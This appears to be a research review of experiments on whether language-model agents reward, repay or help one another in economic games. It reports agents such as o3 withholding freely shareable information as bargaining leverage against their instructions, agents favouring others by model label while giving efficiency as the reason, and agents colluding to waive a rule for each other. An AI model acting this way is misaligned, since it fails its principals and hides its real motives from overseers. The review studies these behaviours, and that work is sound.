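Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for cues that let participants guess what an experimenter hopes to find. Language models may be especially sensitive to these cues because they have read so many descriptions of experiments. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) told their agents that future interactions were uncertain, but not that the public goods game would repeat, in case the models had learned from the research literature that cooperation pays in repeated games.

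Even the name of a game can be a cue. *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) compared public goods games under the names "Teamwork" and "Taxation". Under "Teamwork", agents contributed more than the human average of 60%. In another test, with five simulations of each condition, agents contributed about 60% of their money when others could see the amounts and about 35% when they couldn't. Agents may have given more when contributions were visible because they could get credit for them. They may also have taken the mention of visibility as a hint that contributing was the right thing to do.

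Describing the agent's character in the prompt also has a large effect. When *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) changed only the persona, the model gave another player 49.1% of its money with a generous persona and 22.1% with a selfish one. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) found that some models also reacted strongly to small changes in wording. Gemini and Grok were erratic, while Claude and Llama barely changed their splits under different system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Testing with a single prompt may therefore be enough to characterise some models but quite misleading for others.

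Some cues are in the record rather than the instructions. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, let Claude Opus 4.8 share resources with another agent and varied that agent's label separately from the model behind it. Claude shared 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus 4.8, and 15% of the time with Opus 4.8 labelled as GPT-5.5. When it shared with agents labelled Claude, it usually said it was maximising efficiency. An experiment on credit that displays model names could therefore measure favouritism, and the agents' explanations wouldn't reveal it.

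Anagnou and Salge (2026) make a broader version of this complaint in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. They define a stake as anything an agent acts as if it cares about. They argue that much research on norms among language models writes the stakes into the prompt, and so cannot reveal the stakes that models bring from training. They suggest removing the agents' means of affecting one another's stakes and checking whether the behaviour persists. For credit, that means ensuring that no agent can reciprocate or punish after the payment. If agents still pay their helpers, the habit came from outside the game.

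### Paying contributors when no norm is stated

No published study appears to have measured the spontaneous credit rate in a repeated game, so the evidence is indirect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment, in which agents could pay one another for contributing to a common pool but were not told to pursue any goal or follow any norm.

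Seven copies of one model played fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute to the group's pool. The pool grew by 60%, and the group shared it equally. In one group, members then got another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on one another. Each token spent on a reward raised another member's payoff by 1, and each token spent on punishment lowered it by 3. The program changed the agents' labels every round, so an agent that received a reward could not recognise the giver later and repay it.

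| | Average contribution (of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|
| People in the original experiment | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

People punished more than they rewarded, while all nine model versions tested did the opposite. It seems that agents will sometimes reward one another at a loss to themselves without being instructed to.

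Llama's ratio of 0.06 doesn't measure how often its agents credit a contributor, because it would be the same whether they had given 100 rewards or 10,000. The ratio also doesn't show who received the rewards, so agents that gave a token to everybody would look the same as agents that rewarded only contributors. Llama's groups would provide few low contributions for comparison anyway, because its agents contributed at least 15 tokens 92% of the time. The prompt also described one group as having the possibility of "sanctions or rewards", which suggests a use for the tokens.

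The wish to earn rewards may have mattered as much as the wish to give them. One Llama agent wrote that a full contribution might influence the others' decisions about rewards and punishments. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5 tokens or fewer 69% of the time, and one of its agents explained that contributing nothing maximised its own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the experiments in early 2025, with five runs for most models, and newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

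### Repayment in trust games

In the standard trust game, the receiver, or trustee, can return any share of the money. The receiver knows who helped, but it has to name an amount, so it can't overlook the option to repay.

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard in versions from late 2023. Without a persona, the models still sent and returned money, but they adjusted little to what their partners did. Personas changed the amounts considerably:

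| Share returned by the receiver | Selfish, one round | Selfish, repeated | Unselfish, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18% | 28% | 37% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 7% | 19% | 53% |
| Claude | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Bard | 17% | 9% | 32% |

Changing one word in the persona raised ChatGPT-4's repayment in the repeated game from 19% to 53%, a larger difference than between any two models given the same persona. People's repayments differed by only 9 points between the same two conditions. These models are now outdated, but the result is a good reason to distrust any measure of repayment taken with a prompt that describes the agent's character.

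Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, showed each of twenty models five earlier exchanges and asked it to predict the share that a new receiver would return. They used this prediction to generate five new exchanges, showed those to the model, and repeated the process thirty times. Because each step passes on little evidence, the predictions drift from the starting values towards the model's general expectation. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the 37% that people return on average. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns.

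A model may correctly estimate how much people usually repay without tending to repay anything itself. Yan and colleagues therefore also showed GPT-4.1 one earlier exchange, had it play the receiver, and tried to predict its choices from that exchange and the expectations they had measured. The predictions correlated with its choices at 0.82, but the correlation was still 0.79 when they replaced the measured expectations with the assumption that every share was equally likely. GPT-4.1's choices apparently depended mostly on the exchange it had just been shown, so its general expectations added little to the predictions.

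### Does spontaneous giving survive reasoning?

Li and Shirado use "spontaneous" to mean giving without deliberating. They borrowed the idea from research on people, some of which found that those who decide faster cooperate more. Their main experiment ran 100 trials in each condition, and in each trial GPT-4o made a single choice in a four-player public goods game. It contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly and in 33% when it reasoned in fifteen steps. Prompting the model to reconsider its first decision cut contributions by 57.7%.

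The steps may explain part of the fall. GPT-4o wrote its own sub-questions, and in one five-step example the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest. A model that follows such a plan is following an instruction to be selfish, even though it wrote the instruction itself.

Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same companies:

| Cooperated, out of 100 | Prisoner's dilemma, ordinary | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning | Public goods, ordinary | Public goods, reasoning |
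|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Reasoning models cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the drop varied by model. Claude's rate hardly fell, and DeepSeek V3 rarely cooperated in the first place.

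These single-round games measure how readily an agent helps strangers. Nobody has helped the agent yet, so it has nothing to repay. The ten-round games come closer to measuring reciprocity. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in groups of four in every combination and ran each one 100 times. In mixed groups, o1 contributed more over time as GPT-4o's contributions benefited it, and GPT-4o contributed less. In groups with two of each model, contributions started at 57.5% and ended below 50%. The increase in o1's contributions might be repayment, but Li and Shirado compare it to a bandwagon effect, in which an agent does what the others are doing. A public goods game can't show which explanation is right, because an agent's contributions benefit free-riders and helpers alike.

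By 2026, some models distinguished sharply between partners who had cooperated and those who had defected. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected, whereas GPT-4o's rates were 67.2% and 18.3%. These rates measure conditional cooperation and are little evidence of whether agents would single out a helper for credit.

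### Personas, personality traits and direct instructions

The effect of describing an agent's character depends considerably on the wording. In *The machine psychology of cooperation* (2025), Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 one of five kinds of role: altruistic, cooperative, competitive, selfish or control. For example, one altruistic role was "a selfless philanthropist" and one competitive role was "a ruthless equities trader". The control prompts described the model as a participant in a psychology experiment or as a helpful assistant, or gave it no role at all.

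The agents played six rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against four programmed partners. One always cooperated, one always defected, one played tit-for-tat, and one played tit-for-tat but opened with defection. Phelps and Russell used three wordings for each kind of role and varied details that shouldn't matter, such as capitalization, move labels and the order of the options. They also ran a single-round game of giving, repeated their trials, and used two randomness settings and three versions of GPT-3.5. By their count, the experiments produced 32,400 observations.

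Altruistic and cooperative agents cooperated most, followed by the control group, then selfish and competitive agents. The altruistic and cooperative agents also adjusted to their partners, although Phelps and Russell had expected altruistic agents to keep cooperating even with partners who exploited them. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so the study's lasting value is in its design. The control group is not entirely neutral, because "helpful assistant" already suggests helping. Only the agents with no role could provide an estimate of spontaneous credit, and even their instructions told them to earn money for themselves.

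Personality traits had much weaker effects in negotiation. Jiang and Akçakır (2025), in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, gave agents roles in negotiations where each side had a fallback if the talks failed. Without an explicit instruction to cooperate, agents' success rates were 50–80% lower than with one, and 50–60% lower than those of people in earlier studies. Making agents agreeable had a marginal effect, and other traits had no consistent effect.

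These results may be compatible with those of Phelps and Russell. One of their cooperative roles always seeks the best outcome for everyone, which nearly determines the agent's move in a prisoner's dilemma, whereas "agreeable" leaves open which terms a negotiator should accept. If so, persona prompts work best when they are close to instructions, and credit from an agent with such a persona is prompted credit.

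### Cooperation among competing agents

In *Shall We Team Up*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the hints altogether. They define spontaneous cooperation as cooperation that arises without explicit instructions to cooperate and does not come from a model's training in human values. Their prompts avoid lines such as "you may cooperate" and revealing terms such as "price war".

In one of Wu and colleagues' three scenarios, 24 GPT-4 agents each picked a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average won $1. Tied agents each won the full $1, so all 24 would win if they picked the same number. The agents held zero to three rounds of group discussion before choosing, and the researchers ran each version 15 times.

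The agents' choices became more alike as discussion went on, and some agents wrote that they agreed with the consensus. When the prompt told them they must cooperate, all the agents picked the same number after one round of discussion. The choices of agents with an uncooperative persona varied much more. Claude 3 Sonnet's choices moved closer together after one round of discussion but then spread out again, unlike GPT-4's.

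Wu and colleagues take the gap between instructed and uninstructed agents as strong evidence that the uninstructed cooperation was spontaneous. The gap shows that the original prompt had less effect than an order to cooperate, but not that the prompt had no effect or that the models' training in human values played no part. The program also made the agents talk to one another, and the rule about ties rewarded agreement. No agent had to give anything up or identify a helper, so the result is better evidence of coordination than of credit. The models date from 2023 and early 2024.

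### Recent models that help without being asked

Cassel and colleagues tested newer models in realistic work settings, with prompts that never suggested helping. In one setting, an agent with a coding task saw another agent on a shared message channel struggling with a proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro offered practical help in 29% of sessions, more than any of the other four models. Grok 4.3 never offered comfort. Across seven settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed what the researchers call apparent regard for other agents' welfare 38% of the time, compared with 27–32% for the other models.

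These are rates of unprompted help, and most recipients had done nothing for the agent. In a comparison closer to repayment, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 comforted a struggling peer in 14% of cases and a subagent working for them in 43%. Gratitude for the subagent's work would explain the difference, but so would a manager's sense of responsibility, as Cassel and colleagues suggest. The subagent had also just received abusive comments, whereas the peer was only stuck.

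When a user asked Claude to build an experiment on another model, Claude added an unprompted closing message 15% of the time that told the subject about the experiment and thanked it. This looks like spontaneous acknowledgement, since the subject had supplied the data Claude needed. But Claude could also have copied the convention of debriefing human participants along with the rest of a standard experiment. In some cases the program wouldn't have delivered the message under its default settings. Cassel and colleagues leave reciprocity to future work.

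Agents in *Trilemma* (2026) used the language of debt more directly. In a simulated workplace, pairs of agents decided which of them would take an unwanted task, and 31 of 180 agents (17%) offered the other a favour, sometimes with words such as "I owe you one". In one model's written reasoning, gratitude was one of four motives for these offers, along with strategy, consolation and rhetoric. The 17% is a share of agents rather than of occasions of help, and many offers came before the other agent had agreed to anything, so it isn't a credit rate.

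Agents also helped peers without being asked in a 2026 incident that nobody had designed as a test of cooperation. Cassel and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that agents joined a group effort outside their assigned tasks because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some gave up their own task scores to test methods for the others.

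One possible explanation is that training that rewards a whole group for its joint result can strengthen self-sacrifice, which may then persist where no shared reward exists. The agents may also have been complying with requests and pressure from other agents, or reproducing a pattern from human writing, in which good teammates help one another. Under any of these explanations, one incident can't show how often agents help, because that also requires a count of the occasions when an agent could have helped but didn't. The agents were also reading one another's messages, so a hundred of them helping might count as one event rather than a hundred independent decisions.

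## Paying agents to help

An experimenter can pay agents to help one another. Suppose agent P sends agent W a piece of information, and W uses it to earn $10,000. In one version of the game, the program then gives P a $1,000 bonus as a reward for helping. In another, W repays P with $1,000 of its own money. P earns the same either way, but only the second version requires W to notice the help and give something up for it.

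A bonus makes helping profitable even if the recipient has never helped anybody. If agents help more once there is a bonus, they are responding to the money or to the hint that sharing matters, so the increase isn't evidence that they credit their own helpers. The rewards in the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues were closer to repayment, because group members bought them for one another with their own tokens.

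### Ten agents and free information

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested such a bonus in a game where an agent loses nothing by helping. Ten copies of one model worked for 20 rounds in a simulated company. Each agent started with its own set of the company's 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a region's market data. An agent always had two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces, and earned $10,000 for each task it submitted with all four. On its turn, it could request pieces, send pieces and submit tasks as often as it liked. A directory listed who held what, and a revenue board listed what everyone had earned.

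Sending a piece cost the sender nothing and earned it nothing, and the sender kept a copy, so a purely selfish agent would have had no reason to refuse a request. Every agent's prompt also included instructions to maximise the whole system's revenue and cooperate with the others. An agent that followed them would have answered every request.

Yadav and colleagues wrote a program that requests every missing piece, answers every request and submits every finished task. It completed 204 tasks on average, which they use as the ceiling. But the rules allow about 380, because if all the agents sent all their pieces to everyone in the first round, each could submit two tasks in every later round.

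The researchers ran five episodes per condition on eight models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 161 tasks, o3-mini 102.8 and the more capable o3 only 34.4. Across the eight models, the correlation between tasks completed and a standard capability rating was 0.16. With so few models, a 95% interval around that figure runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the experiment can't show whether more capable models cooperate less, more or about the same.

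### Automating one side of the exchange

An agent can do poorly because it won't share or because it manages its own work badly. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In the automated-request test, the program requested every missing piece from the listed holders each round, and the agents decided what to send. In the automated-fulfilment test, the program truthfully answered every request, and the agents only had to ask for pieces and submit tasks.

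| Tasks completed, as a share of the ceiling | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Fulfilment automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
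| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when requests were automated, so it evidently shares when asked. It had trouble asking for what it needed and submitting its work. The models o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini seem to have the opposite problem. All three exceeded 90% when the program sent information for them and stayed below 20% when they had to send it themselves. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these three models can do the work but withhold information. In the plain-language summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, they write that many models refused to help.

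### Leverage as repayment in advance

The strongest evidence of deliberate withholding comes from o3's written reasoning. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 private thoughts for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39.3% of o3's thoughts, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Claude's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything, and another called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". GPT-5-mini proposed direct swaps.

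An agent that uses leverage wants repayment before it has helped, which reverses the order of direct reciprocity. If two agents both insist on receiving first, neither sends anything. Strict swapping also shuts out agents with nothing to offer. If each agent starts with ten pieces, there is about a 42% chance that a given requester holds nothing the other agent needs. The two could not trade in that case, even though one could help the other for free.

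A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent also considered what it might get in return, but it drew the opposite conclusion and decided to answer two requests first "to build goodwill". Agents of both models apparently expected that helping would affect later help, but they differed on who had to go first.

Some of o3's bargaining may have come from a misunderstanding. The agent that waited for replies wrote that it did so to "retain what I need", although it would have kept any piece it sent. In their printed prompt, Yadav and colleagues tell agents to "transfer" information and don't mention that the sender keeps a copy. An agent could have worked this out from its own list, which didn't shrink after it sent something. The piece used for bargaining had a value of 100, but these values didn't affect what a task earned. If o3 thought it was giving away scarce and valuable goods, it would have seen helping as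 a loss.

The word search is also crude because it counts every use of "leverage", whatever the agent meant. But o3 used such terms 373 times, far more than any other model, so unrelated uses are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

### Was o3-mini unwilling or overloaded?

The evidence of withholding is much weaker for o3-mini. It answered 94.6% of requests when nothing was automated, and only 0.1% of its thoughts contained the phrases about withholding. Its poor result with automated requests therefore needs another explanation.

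Automating requests cut o3-mini's output by two-thirds, from 102.8 tasks to about 35, and GPT-5-mini's by half. It should have made the game easier, because the agents no longer had to request anything. A model that simply doesn't share should do about as badly as before, as o3 did, so something about the automated requests made o3-mini and GPT-5-mini perform worse.

A second clue is how often agents submitted tasks for which they already had all the pieces:

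| | o3 | GPT-5-mini | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered, nothing automated | 60.1% | 45.4% | 94.6% | 108.1% |
| Requests answered, requests automated | 61.7% | 65.0% | 76.5% | 95.9% |
| Finished tasks submitted, nothing automated | 44.6% | 95.1% | 95.4% | 99.8% |
| Finished tasks submitted, requests automated | 42.6% | 70.5% | 60.7% | 96.2% |
| Finished tasks submitted, fulfilment automated | 100.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

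(Answer rates can exceed 100% because the researchers also counted pieces that agents sent unasked.)

Submitting a finished task earns money for both the agent and the group, so an agent has no reason to hold one back. Yet o3-mini left nearly 40% of its finished tasks unsubmitted when the program made the requests, and none when the program sent the pieces. This suggests that o3-mini was overloaded. An agent with a list of requests to answer may spend its turn on them and neglect its own tasks. It may also fail to notice that pieces have arrived if it never asked for them.

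Missed submissions explain only part of the shortfall. If o3-mini had submitted every task that became ready, it would have completed about 58, or 28% of the ceiling, plus whatever it managed on the replacement tasks. The rest of the gap comes from pieces that arrived late or never arrived. Even small gaps in sharing can hold up many tasks, because each task needs four pieces. If each missing piece had a 76.5% chance of arriving in a given round, all four would arrive together only 34% of the time.

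Overload could explain these late and missing pieces too, since an agent with many requests may overlook some. To test this, the experimenters could limit how many automated requests reach each agent per turn. An overloaded agent should then answer a larger share of them, while an unwilling agent should not.

The answer rate is an imperfect measure of willingness to help, because several agents may hold the same piece and a requester that asks all of them needs only one reply. With clearer instructions, DeepSeek-R1 answered 56.9% of requests but still completed 166.4 tasks, so some unanswered requests did not reduce the group's output.

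### A bonus, clearer instructions and less information

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the original game, one at a time. The first gave agents a bonus of $1,000, or 10% of a task's value, for each piece they sent to another agent. The program paid the bonus and charged the recipient nothing. The second gave agents explicit instructions to request all the information they needed, send what others requested, and submit tasks as soon as they could. The third limited visibility by removing the revenue board, public system messages and the record of the agent's own earlier thoughts.

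| Tasks completed | Original game | Bonus | Explicit instructions | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 | 100.0 (+190.7%) | 62.8 (+82.6%) | 42.0 (+22.1%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 137.3 (+74.5%) | 156.8 (+99.3%) | 117.1 (+48.8%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 137.3 (+46.8%) | 166.4 (+78.0%) | 118.0 (+26.2%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 14.2 (+20.3%) | 19.4 (+64.4%) | 25.2 (+113.6%) |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 123.0 (+19.6%) | 128.8 (+25.3%) | 133.0 (+29.4%) |
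| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 68.2 (+9.6%) | 75.0 (+20.6%) | 64.4 (+3.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 162.8 (+1.1%) | 164.8 (+2.4%) | 161.8 (+0.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 125.8 (−4.7%) | 139.8 (+5.9%) | 112.2 (−15.0%) |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output. Each condition had only five episodes, but the increase is many times larger than the spread between episodes. Claude's output fell 4.7%, which is well within the margin of error.

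Yadav and colleagues conclude that small bonuses help models that withhold information, and that explicit instructions help models that struggle with the work. Of the eight models, only o3 gained more from the bonus than from the instructions, so only o3 fits the first claim. GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which the automation tests had also classed as withholding, did better with instructions. The paper lists GPT-5-mini among the withholding models in one place and among those that lack competence in another.

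Even for o3, more sharing accounted for only about half of the gain. Dividing the number of tasks its agents completed by the share of finished tasks they submitted shows that they had all the pieces for about 77 tasks in the original game and 129 with the bonus. The rest of the gain came from submitting more of these tasks, 77% instead of 45%, although the bonus paid nothing for submitting. The number of messages per completed task fell by about half, so perhaps less haggling left the agents with more attention for their own work.

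With explicit instructions, o3 had all the pieces for about 86 tasks and submitted 73% of them. It answered slightly fewer requests than in the original game. The instructions also told o3 to send what others requested, but they mainly got it to submit its finished tasks. The bonus did considerably more to spread information.

None of this proves that o3 is selfish, because an agent that cares only about the group would also have a new reason to send pieces if the bonus counts towards the system's revenue. The agent can also infer from the bonus that the experimenters value sharing. To separate these explanations, the program could take the bonus out of the recipients' earnings, so that sharing a piece paid the sender but added no extra revenue to the group.

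A flat bonus also pays for help that nobody needs. An agent starting with ten pieces could send all ten to each of the nine others in the first round and collect $90,000, as much as it would earn from nine tasks. In this game that would have helped everyone by spreading the information early. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent more unrequested pieces with the bonus, raising its answer rate to 126.2%, but it completed only about two more tasks. If reading messages took time or money, the same bonus could harm a group by filling its inboxes with useless information.

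The effect of limited visibility is hard to interpret because the researchers removed three kinds of information at once. Hiding the revenue board might reduce rivalry, but losing its earlier thoughts could make an agent either drop a bargaining plan or forget who needs what. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) changed only how many of their peers' past actions agents could see. They ran groups of ten copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B in six games. Seeing more tended to help, or at least do no harm, when individual and group interests broadly agreed, but it hurt when they conflicted. In a public goods game, the group did best when agents couldn't see individual peers' actions at all.

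By that pattern, hiding information in Yadav and colleagues' game should have lowered output, because helping cost nothing and served the stated goal. Output fell for Claude but rose for most of the other models. One difference is that Ilami and Heydari revealed actions but not payoffs, whereas the revenue board in Yadav and colleagues' game showed everyone's earnings and may have encouraged agents to compete.

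Yadav and colleagues did not measure credit in any of these conditions, but their records could show whether agents repaid help with information. The records could be used to compare how often an agent answered requests from agents that had already helped it with how often it answered requests from agents that had ignored it. If the bonus raised both rates equally, it made agents more helpful but not more reciprocal.

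### Does the size of the stakes matter?

In theory, a $1 bonus on a $10 task should work as well as a $1,000 bonus on a $10,000 task. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't change the best choice for an agent that cares only about those payoffs. In their experiments, Pal and colleagues instead changed the gain from defecting relative to the reward for cooperating.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested this with 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Each of five models played copies of itself in five languages, at ten payoff scales from one-hundredth to a thousand times the original. The payoffs were penalties for agents to minimise: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 6 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defected, 0 for the defector and 10 for the cooperator. The researchers also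 told each agent in its prompt that it was either cooperative or selfish.

Cooperation changed with scale in every model. The last two columns give the cooperation rate of agents with the cooperative persona minus that of agents with the selfish one:

| Model | Lowest and highest cooperation rate | Persona effect, two smallest scales | Persona effect, larger scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27% and 91% | −44 points | −30 points |
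| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% and 68% | −14 points | +2 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% and 87% | −46 points | +22 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% and 49% | −91 points | −68 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% and 45% | −22 points | +21 points |

Grok mostly defected at the smallest stakes and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the stakes rose. These opposite trends partly cancel out in the average, which varied by only 15 points. Most of the large changes occurred at or below the original scale. Han and colleagues suggest that models may process decimals differently from whole numbers, but their experiment can't separate this from the other explanations they offer.

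The persona results suggest another possibility, that the models sometimes read the penalties as points to gain. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. If they misread the penalties this way, the move that Han and colleagues count as cooperation would be the selfish choice, because it would earn 10 instead of 6 against a defector and 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator. The Chinese and Arabic prompts made this mistake easier by describing penalties but asking agents to maximise a reward. Han and colleagues checked that they had recorded the moves correctly, but not that the models understood the game. Some of the apparent effect of stakes may therefore come from models misreading the goal more often at some scales than at others. Repeating the games with rewards instead of penalties would test this.

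A smaller study from the previous year has the same weakness. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran games in English and Vietnamese with the same penalties multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. As the stakes shrank, GPT-4o became more selfish, Mistral Large became less selfish, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent trend. The researchers suspected that Claude was maximising its penalties in the Vietnamese games with the smallest stakes.

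Huynh and colleagues also varied the incentive to contribute in a three-player public goods game. A player could contribute 10 points, and the program multiplied the pool by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 before dividing it equally. Cooperation generally rose with the multiplier in all three models. At 1.1, a contributor gets back 3.67 of its 10 points and so loses 6.33, while each of the other two players gains 3.67. At 2.9, the contributor loses only 0.33 and each of the others gains 9.67. The agents may have contributed more because they lost less by contributing or because the others gained more. A bonus for contributing at a fixed multiplier would reduce the contributor's loss without changing the others' gain.

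These results are a reason to be careful in interpreting the bonus in the free-information game. Yadav and colleagues tested only one amount, so it is unknown whether o3 would respond to $100, or to the same 10% bonus written as one point on a ten-point task.

### When the bonus stops

Yadav and colleagues gave the bonus throughout each episode, so they could not tell whether agents would keep helping without it. No published experiment appears to have tested this for help between language-model agents. Since the bonus doesn't change a model's parameters, any lasting effect would have to come from the record of earlier rounds in the prompt. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports the closest direct test, on agents that had learned to waive a rule for each other. The behaviour mostly continued after the reward stopped but ended when the agents' memory was wiped.

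Agents could likewise keep helping after the bonus ends if they treat a record of sharing as a precedent. They could also help less than they did before the bonus if they conclude that sharing is only worth doing for money. A simple test would be to pay the bonus for the first ten rounds, announce its end, and continue for another ten. The test would need comparison groups that never had a bonus, because agents have fewer requests to answer in later rounds as information spreads.

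Rewards given during training can have longer-lasting effects because they change the model's parameters. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, trained three small models on a task where each agent sees part of a table of ratings and the team has to find the best option. Unlike a flat bonus, the reward for a message depends on how useful it is. If a true rating raises two teammates' probability of the right answer from 1/4 to 1/2, each gains one bit of information, so the message is worth two bits. Repeating what everyone knows brings no reward, and inventing a rating brings a penalty.

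Chen and colleagues then tested the models on seven new tasks. In one of them, Qwen3-8B disclosed 74.3% of its private facts, up from 68.5% before training. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 24.5% to 33.9%, and Gemma-3-4B from 9.9% to 15.3%. So some of the extra sharing carried over beyond the training game. However, when the researchers classified failures in conversations from three of the new tasks, they found information withholding in 18.7% of them, against 18.5% before training. The agents in these tasks also shared a common goal, so the results don't show whether they would keep helping a partner whose success didn't benefit them.

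## Promises of repayment and binding contracts

Yadav and colleagues paid agents bonuses for sharing. Agents can also arrange payment among themselves if one that needs help promises to repay whoever provides it. The promise will attract help only if the potential helper has a reason to believe it.

### Four kinds of promise

Suppose agent P can give up 1 point so that agent W gains 2, and W promises to send P 1.5 points afterwards. If W keeps the promise, both end up half a point ahead. If W breaks it, W gains 2 and P loses 1. Breaking the promise saves W 1.5 points, so if both agents care only about their own points, P should help only if W would lose at least that much for doing so.

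| What backs the promise | What W loses by breaking it | When a self-interested P should help |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Never |
| Future dealings with P | P's later help | When δ is at least 0.75 |
| W's reputation | Help from others who find out | When δ times q is at least 0.75 |
| An enforced contract | The 1.5 points, or a larger penalty | Even in a single round with a stranger |

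If P and W deal repeatedly, and P helps in every round until W breaks a promise and never again after that, W earns 0.5 points a round by always repaying, or 0.5/(1 − δ) in total. If W breaks its first promise, it earns 2 points and then nothing. Repaying is at least as good when 0.5/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 0.75. At δ = 0.8, for example, repaying earns 2.5 points, compared with 2 for breaking the promise.

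To model reputation, assume that W meets a new helper each round. Each helper has probability q of knowing about W's broken promises, and refuses to help if it knows. If W never repays, it earns 2 in the first round and 2 in every later round in which the helper doesn't know, for an expected discounted total of 2 + 2(1 − q)δ/(1 − δ). Repaying is at least as good when δq ≥ 0.75, so at δ = 0.8, q would have to be at least about 0.94.

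In both cases the threshold is the promised repayment divided by the benefit of the help, here 1.5/2 = 0.75. A generous promise is therefore harder to believe than a modest one. If W promised only 1.2 points, the threshold would fall to 0.6, and P would still make a net gain.

Economists call a promise cheap talk when it is not binding and making it does not change anyone's payoff. Such messages can still be informative when the players' interests are aligned enough, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) explains. For example, two agents that both want to meet have no reason to lie about where they are going. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, defecting earns one more point whatever the partner has announced, so Tewolde and colleagues exclude cheap talk from the mechanisms they test.

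Reputation, legal contracts and contracts enforced by software all have practical weaknesses. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that reputation requires accurate monitoring and patient players, while legal contracts leave some cases out and are costly to enforce. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) says that nobody knows how reliably language-model agents respond to legal threats or social norms, and predicts that contracts enforced by software will be more useful in the short term. But software can enforce a contract about outside events only if it has a reliable digital source of information about them.

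### A contract for the prisoner's dilemma

Take the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when only one player defects. Add an enforced contract under which every player that cooperates collects M points from the other. The agent's own payoffs become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | M |
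| **Agent defects** | 3 − M | 1 |

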